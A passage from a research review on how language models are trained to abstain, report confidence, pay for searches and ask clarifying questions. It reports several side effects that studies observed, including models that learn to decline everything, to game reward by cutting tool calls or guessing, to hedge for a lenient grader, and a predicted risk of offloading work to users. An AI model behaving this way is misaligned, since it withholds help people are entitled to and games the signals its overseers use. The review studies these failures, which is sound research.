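Che and colleagues, who showed how a model can learn to decline everything, recommend that the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and that a separate program apply the threshold afterwards. A confidence report doesn't get stuck the way a trained habit of declining can. If it falls to 0 on questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, the Brier penalty still pushes it back up, and the correction is larger the further the report is from the model's actual accuracy.

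They also recommend giving a right answer more weight than the Brier penalty. RLCR's equal weights are safe, but they give a calibrated model an expected reward of p², where p is its chance of answering correctly. That curve is almost flat near 0, so the model gains very little from improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.05 adds only 0.0024 to the expected reward, compared with 0.042 when right answers have a weight of 2.

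Che and colleagues used that weight on the question mixture that had made models stop answering. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of high-accuracy questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the share ended at 98%. For both models, a simple classifier read confidence from the model's internal activity after the question, instead of the model stating it in words. The researchers acknowledge that stated confidence might behave differently.

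Mohamadi and colleagues, who developed Reinforced Hesitation, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with RLCR on the MATH problems and discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the break-even threshold. The table compares the results with those of their own models, each trained to abstain at one penalty.

| Error penalty | RLCR, declined | RLCR, points per 100 problems | Trained abstention, declined | Trained abstention, points per 100 problems |
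|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80 | 6% | 81 |
| 2 | 13% | 69 | 8% | 74 |
| 5 | 13% | 52 | 13% | 56 |
| 10 | 55% | 17 | 34% | 35 |

At a penalty of 10, trained abstention leads by 18.6 points. Part of that lead comes from small errors in RLCR's confidence. When the threshold rose from 0.83 to 0.91, RLCR withheld another 41 answers per hundred problems. About 92% of those answers were right, just above the 91% needed to break even, so its confidence in them was slightly too low. Keeping them would have raised its score from about 17 points to 23. A developer with labelled data could correct this error, but trained abstention would still lead by about 12 points.

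RLCR used the same model for all penalties, while trained abstention needed a new model for each one. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model for all penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with about 50 for RLCR.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two approaches on short factual questions with Qwen3-14B. In one, they used reinforcement learning to train models to answer or abstain at a stated threshold. In the other, the original model answered every question and a scorer estimated the probability that each answer was right. The scorer was either the original model's own judgement, converted into a calibrated probability, or a selector trained on 8,000 graded answers.

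The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the researchers had not used in reinforcement training. A right answer earns 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer loses points equal to the threshold, and abstaining scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, answers wrong | TriviaQA, points per 100 questions | NQ-Open, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
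| Best version of trained abstention | 28% | 22% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Original model's calibrated judgement | 20% | 23% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 4.2 | −1.2 |

The selector did best on both sets, but on NQ-Open it scored below the always-abstain baseline. Terven and colleagues had calibrated it on TriviaQA, and its probabilities didn't carry over well enough to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, about 34% of its answers there were wrong, more than twice the break-even rate of 15%.

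Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the selector's coverage of TriviaQA from about 41% to 21%, while the best trained-abstention model's coverage fell by only 2 points. One possible reason, which Terven and colleagues point out, is that if all the sampled responses to a question are attempts, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model can't learn about the threshold by comparing the responses.

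The selector also had the advantage of learning from 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement run used 504. The results of the reinforcement runs varied widely with the random seed.

Much of the disagreement between the three studies comes from their different set-ups. Mohamadi and colleagues let their models reason before abstaining, while Che and colleagues did not. Terven and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning and limited responses to 32 tokens. Answering every question lost points on the mixture that Che and colleagues used, but on the MATH problems it lost points only at the highest penalty.

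Training a model to abstain therefore looks most promising when the model can reason before responding and the developer knows in advance how serious an error would be. Confidence reports suit products where errors are more serious for some users than for others, provided someone checks the calibration on the kinds of questions those users ask.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a model trained to abstain. On HotpotQA, that model's calibration error was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. But they told the model never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which it had never learned to do, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it abstains.

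### Whether the number guides the model's decisions

Applying an external threshold to a model's stated confidence guarantees that the decision follows that confidence. When the model makes the decision itself, it may ignore its stated confidence, as the models Wang and colleagues tested did when errors were heavily penalized.

Kumaran compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to their answer options. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence stated on a worded scale scored 0.53 to 0.65.

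As an earlier section described, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the models answered than of whether they were right. But a model could produce this pattern by withholding answers when its confidence is low, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of being right. To test this explanation, Kumaran statistically removed what stated confidence had in common with the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. So stated confidence seems to include some readiness to answer that has little to do with the evidence for the answer.

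Kumaran also found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B that was specific to its stated confidence. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how often the model later stood by its answers. The model's stated confidence and its decision to stand by an answer therefore appear to share an internal cause, at least in that model.

None of these models had RLCR training, which scores a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was right and should make that confidence more accurate. The RLCR experiments don't show whether the training also changes the model's own decisions, because a program outside the model applied the thresholds. A direct test would let an RLCR-trained model choose whether to show its answer to a user, as in Kumaran's experiment, and check whether its choices follow its stated confidence.

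### When the model learns the grader's mistakes

During training, the outcome is whatever the grader decides. If the grader rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share n of wrong ones, the report that earns most is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)n,

the probability that the grader will accept the answer. A model with a 0.9 chance of being right should report 0.72 if the grader rejects one right answer in five. At an error penalty of 3, that would keep a good answer from the user.

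Such mistakes are common when a program compares an answer with a list of accepted wordings. Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses by hand, with help from ChatGPT, and found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right, as were all 64 marked right. They had chosen the sample to include certain kinds of cases, so these figures don't give the overall error rate, but they do show that this grader's mistakes were mostly right answers marked wrong.

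RLCR's training on HotpotQA also used exact matching, and so did the test that gave a calibration error of 0.03. That figure therefore measures how well the model predicts whether its answer will exactly match the reference answer. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors can make training unstable.

A language model used as a grader can make the opposite mistake and accept vague answers. Suppose it accepts a hedged reply 40% of the time, while a specific answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under RLCR, the hedged reply earns 0.16 on average and the specific answer earns 0.09. The model being trained would learn to hedge, and its stated confidence of 0.4 would look perfectly calibrated.

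Small grading errors matter most at high penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues found that 0.4% of the responses from their penalty-10 model were marked wrong only because of notation, such as a different command for writing a fraction. Each one scored −10 instead of 1, which lowered the model's score by about 4.5 points per hundred problems. If a grader rejected one right answer in ten, a system that honestly reported its chance of being marked right could never report more than 0.9, so it would never answer if its threshold were 0.91. A developer who knew the error rate, and that it was the same for all questions, could compensate by lowering the threshold to 0.82.

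## Training models to pay for information or ask for help

Instead of declining to answer, a model with low confidence can search the web, run a test on its own code or ask the user what they meant. Each of these steps takes time or money, so several research groups have added a penalty for them to the training reward to teach the model when a step is worthwhile.

Most of these rewards multiply the score by a discount after a search instead of subtracting a penalty. With a discount of 0.6, a right answer earns 1 point without a search and 0.6 after one, and a wrong answer earns 0 either way. The model should search if 0.6 times its chance of being right afterwards is greater than its chance now. Unlike a subtracted penalty, the discount takes nothing away when the answer is wrong, so it lowers the expected reward very little on questions the model will probably fail. If a search raises the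 chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.15, a discount of 0.9 still lets the expected reward rise from 0.1 to 0.135, while a subtracted penalty of 0.1 would lower it to 0.05.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

The model needs the odds before it chooses a step. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimates them separately and puts them in the prompt. The paper tests this method on three tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

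The first task is a version of Weitzman's box problem. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1 point. The model can check a box, which discounts its final reward, or commit to one. When the prompt gave each box's probability of holding the prize and the model could reason first, it followed the reference policy in 94% of 100 games. With reasoning switched off, it followed the policy in only 20%. It did so in 23% when the prompt left out the probabilities, which the model could not work out by reasoning.

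As the paper describes it, the reference policy commits to a box when that box's probability exceeds the discount, and otherwise checks the most likely box. This isn't always best with three boxes. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and the discount is 0.55, committing at once earns 0.5 on average, while checking first earns at most 0.43. Still, the result shows that a small model can weigh the discount against a probability when it has both numbers.

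In the second task, the model answered 1,000 PopQA questions and could search once per question, at a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and used separate labelled questions to convert that confidence into a probability, which cut the calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03.

| Policy | Searched | Right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
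| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Same, with its probability in the prompt | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

When the prompt included the probability, the model searched much more if the penalty for searching was small than if it was large. The size of the penalty had only a weak effect when the prompt left the probability out. But including the probability raised the average reward by just 0.01, which could be chance. The researchers did no reinforcement learning on this task.

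They did on the third task, in which the model writes code to read a data file without knowing its format. It has to get three settings right, such as whether commas or tabs separate the columns. The model can run a test to learn one setting or run its code to see whether its guesses work, and each action has its own discount. The filename gives a hint about the settings. A very small separate model learned to estimate the settings' probabilities from the filename, and its top choice was right 67% of the time.

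The best order for testing and running code depends on how much each step reduces the reward. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.81, each guess has a 0.67 chance of being right, and a failed run reveals nothing. If a run multiplies the reward by 0.9, running the code immediately yields an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.48 for doing all three tests first. If a run multiplies it by 0.43, running immediately yields an average of 0.20, compared with 0.23 for testing first.

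Reinforcement learning alone raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always did a test before its first run, regardless of the penalties for tests and runs. When Ding and colleagues put the probabilities in the prompt during training, the reward reached 0.268 and the model ran code first more often when the penalty for a run was low. The comparison slightly favours their method, because the small predictor learned from labelled formats, while the model trained with reinforcement learning alone had to infer the connection from its rewards.

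The improvement over reinforcement learning alone was statistically significant only at the two of the four price ratios where running code had a relatively low price. A fixed policy of running code first, using the predicted settings, did about as well as the trained model at three of the four ratios. The method also needs accurate odds. When the researchers scrambled 40% of the predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, below that of the model trained without any odds. Confidently wrong odds lowered it to 0.203.

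All four price ratios had appeared in training, so this experiment shows that the model can adjust to familiar prices but doesn't show how it would respond to new ones.

### Charging for searches

Ding and colleagues vary the penalty for getting information from one question to the next. Other methods keep the penalty fixed and aim to remove unnecessary tool calls. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, OTC ("optimal tool calls"). In one version of OTC, the model attempts each question several times, and a correct answer earns less reward if it took more calls than the correct attempt with the fewest.

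With Qwen2.5-7B, another version of OTC cut the average number of searches on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 3.3 to 1.0, while accuracy hardly changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. Accuracy fell more with a 3-billion-parameter model, from 40.3% to 35.5%, as the same version cut searches from 1.7 to 1.0. OTC also works for other tools. On 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy of 36.7% while its code interpreter calls fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem.

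These models still searched about once for nearly every question, including those they could have answered from memory. OTC's penalty for searching is small. With a limit of five searches, a correct answer after one search still gets a reward of 0.90, even when another attempt at the same question was correct without searching.

In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) penalized searching more heavily. In their strictest version, if any attempt in a group is right without searching, every attempt that searched gets a reward of 0. They first trained the model on 1,000 example questions, each answered after zero, one or two searches, with the number chosen at random. These examples taught it to vary how much it searched, but not when to search. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B.

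| Training | Natural Questions, right | Searches | HotpotQA, right | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 |
| Free searches | 57.3% | 1.0 | 56.3% | 3.0 |
| OTC | 58.9% | 1.0 | 44.8% | 0.8 |
| MASH, strictest charge | 56.4% | 0.6 | 53.3% | 1.1 |

On HotpotQA, MASH was 3 points less accurate than when searches were free, and it made about a third as many searches. OTC made fewer still, but it searched once for most questions, even those that needed two searches. On Natural Questions, only MASH learned to answer some questions from memory. It answered 36% of the questions that way and got 57% of those right, about the same as its accuracy on the questions it looked up.

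The researchers used a score to choose which saved version of each model trained with a penalty for searching they would test. The score gives a right answer half credit after one search and a third after two. This penalizes searching heavily, so someone who pays a fraction of a cent per search and cares about the answer would prefer a model that searches more.

### Taking the search tool away

MASH is also meant to teach abstention without rewarding it. Gul and colleagues remove the search tool after training and count any request for a search as "I don't know". They compare the MASH model with one trained directly to abstain. To train that second model, they first had to find out which questions it could answer, a step MASH skips. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

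| Model, without search | Natural Questions, right | Wrong | HotpotQA, right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0% | 0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| MASH, strictest charge | 20.9% | 15.5% | 17.3% | 11.6% |
| Trained to abstain | 22.3% | 17.4% | 19.9% | 17.6% |

With an error penalty of 1, MASH scores 5.4 points per hundred questions on Natural Questions, and the model trained to abstain scores 4.9. On HotpotQA, the scores are 5.7 and 2.3. This suggests that charging a model for searches can teach it to decline about as well as training it directly to abstain. But MASH still declines 19% of the Natural Questions items that the untrained model always gets right, and 31% of those on HotpotQA.

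OTC gave no answers on Natural Questions because it asked to search every time. A model that makes one call per question hasn't learned to work without the tool, although Wang and colleagues argue that fewer tool calls encourage a model to rely more on its own reasoning.

Gul and colleagues also trained a model with a ternary reward, and within 25 steps it was declining every question. They graded answers by exact match, which had a similar effect in the TruthRL experiments. The model trained with MASH had the same grader but didn't start declining every question, perhaps because its reward never goes below 0 and searching usually gives it some chance of earning a point.

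The drawback is that a developer can't directly set how cautious MASH is. Under the best policy, the model answers from memory when its chance of being right exceeds the expected reward from searching. A better search engine raises that threshold and a larger charge for searching lowers it, but the harm from a wrong answer doesn't affect it. At an error penalty of 3, MASH scores below the always-abstain baseline on both sets of questions.

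### Clarifying questions at a stated price

A search can't settle what a user meant. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" has different answers for the men's and women's teams. The model can guess, answer for both teams, or ask the user.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and how long an answer to give, based on penalties stated in the prompt. The reward is a score out of 100 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one, minus 0, 2 or 20 points for a clarifying question and 0.1 to 5 points for each word of the assistant's answer. A second copy of the model played the user.

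For each question, the researchers generated 192 conversations at different prices. They found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward at each price and trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. Averaging matters because a single lucky guess can earn a higher reward than a sensible question. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used self-play to teach models when to answer from memory, use a tool or hedge.

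The table shows results for ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which tests general knowledge, and PACIFIC, which uses financial documents.

| Policy | AmbigQA, reward | Asked | PACIFIC, reward | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the prices, with reasoning | −20.1 | 54% | 33.0 | 16% |
| One answer, never ask | 1.3 | 0% | 42.4 | 0% |
| Always ask, then one answer | −9.6 | 100% | 45.5 | 100% |
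| Trained | 6.6 | 40% | 54.3 | 43% |

The trained model asked less often as the price of a question rose, and it adjusted smoothly to new prices between those used in training. The untrained model didn't respond sensibly to price. On AmbigQA, without reasoning, it asked more often when questions cost more.

Some of the improvement came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to ask. On PACIFIC's unambiguous questions, where asking didn't help the untrained model, training still raised the match with the correct answer from 71.5 to 79.5. The trained model asked for clarification on about 21% of those questions, mostly when it didn't need to.

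Ding and colleagues' model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, behaved the same way at every price, whereas Berant and colleagues' method produced a model that adapts to the price. One likely reason is that Berant and colleagues tried every option several times at each price. A model that always tests first produces no examples of what happens when it doesn't test.

### What theory promises a learner that asks

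None of these experiments guarantees that a model will ask when it should. Some learning algorithms have such guarantees, but only under assumptions that language models may not meet.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out the strictest version. On each case, the learner either makes a prediction or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the answer. With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of cases. The main assumption is that the true rule is among those the learner considers.

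A learner that must never make a mistake can have to ask for far more answers than one that is allowed a few. Suppose there are 1,000 possible yes-or-no rules and one of them is always right. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free learner, a learner that can't make mistakes predicts only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and is told the answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so it asks at most 999 times. If it may make one mistake, a better strategy asks at most 43 times. If it always goes with the majority of the remaining rules and sees the answer afterwards, it never asks and makes at most nine mistakes.

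In 2016, David Krueger and colleagues studied a learner that collects a reward after every action but sees its size only if it pays a fee, much as a developer might pay someone to rate a model's work. Seeing a reward helps only with later choices, so it could improve hundreds of decisions early on but doesn't help on the last action. Calculating the exact value of seeing a reward takes too much computation even when the learner is only choosing among a few slot machines, so the researchers tested rules of thumb, which come with no general guarantee. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) addresses the same problem with a planning method that simulates possible futures.

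Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2024) studied mistakes that can't be undone. Ordinary learning algorithms try everything and recover from their mistakes, which doesn't work if one mistake is fatal. In their setting, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of these chances high. A 99.9% chance per action leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 actions. The learner may ask a mentor what to do.

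They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. A learner can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, and if what the learner is told in one situation also applies to similar ones. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm that asks in a shrinking share of cases and ends up nearly as safe as the mentor, though it can't make up for a careless one.

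### Side effects that experiments have shown

Some models learn to guess to avoid the penalty for searching. Under MASH's strictest penalty, a model trained without the preparatory examples stopped searching on HotpotQA altogether. Its accuracy was 27%, compared with 53% with the examples. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also has questions that need several facts, accuracy was 10% instead of 46%.

The strict charge itself encourages this. Suppose four of five attempts answer from memory, each with a 0.3 chance of being right, and the fifth searches and has a 0.56 chance. The search earns a point only if it is right and the other four are all wrong, so it scores 0.13 on average. An answer from memory scores 0.3 on average, so training favours answering from memory even though searching is more accurate.

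Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they added a reward for few calls to the reward for a right answer, instead of multiplying the two. The model raised its total reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. For a model that can't yet use its search results well, cutting calls may be the easiest way to raise its reward. Subtracting a charge isn't wrong in principle, since the priced benchmarks do the same.

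In June 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues warned in *Learning When Not to Act* that penalizing all tool calls equally can also suppress useful ones. Their method, EAPO, includes attempts without tools in every group and penalizes redundant calls mainly on easier questions.

Models search too much when the penalty for searching is small or absent. With no penalty, the model in the MASH comparison used all three searches it was allowed on HotpotQA, and with OTC's mild penalty it still searched for every item in Natural Questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in models without this training, search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made the models 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. The models often searched repeatedly for answers that don't exist. Multiplying the reward by a discount would do little to stop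 this, because a model that is going to earn 0 anyway loses nothing by searching.

A very good helper can also stop a model from learning when to ask. Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. Within 50 training steps, every model was asking for help on every question, even under the strictest charge. Answering the familiar questions from memory would still have been the best policy, but always asking is easy to discover and earns a high reward early in training, when few answers from memory are right. With the search engine, imperfect results had kept the models trying both asking and answering from memory.

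### Side effects that remain predictions

A model could also learn to pass its work to the user. Berant and colleagues apply the same penalty to every clarifying question, regardless of its length or the effort needed to answer it. Asking "Men's or women's?" loses as many points as asking the user to look something up in three reports. A model could therefore lose fewer points by combining several questions into one, which Tang and colleagues had to rule out in their planning benchmark.

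There is no direct evidence yet that trained models try to earn points for the user's work. Berant and colleagues allowed only one clarifying question, told the simulated user not to answer the original question from its own knowledge, and discarded training conversations in which most of the user's final answer hadn't come from the assistant. These precautions make it harder for the assistant to succeed at this, but they also mean the experiment can't show how often it would try.

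*Asking What Matters* addresses part of the problem in software engineering with a training reward that favours questions about information that affects whether the task succeeds and that users can realistically provide. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5's success rate, but the users were again simulated.

Rewarding a model for asking questions without penalizing it for each one could make it ask too many. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward for booking tasks. A language model rated each clarifying question for relevance and clarity, among other things, and the trained model got extra points for including a question in the required format. Its success rate rose from 26% to 46%, and the conversations didn't get longer, so the model didn't ask too many questions. Perhaps this was because the researchers had written ambiguity into the training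 conversations, so that a question was usually needed.

A learner that chooses its own questions may also ask odd ones. *Reliable prediction* describes this problem in active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that people label. The most ambiguous example can look like the most informative one even when no person could sensibly label it. One remedy is to let the learner choose only from realistic questions. The clarification experiments don't test whether models ask odd questions, and a simulated user may answer one that a real person would ignore. To find out, researchers would need to test trained models with real people and record how long each reply takes and how often people give up.
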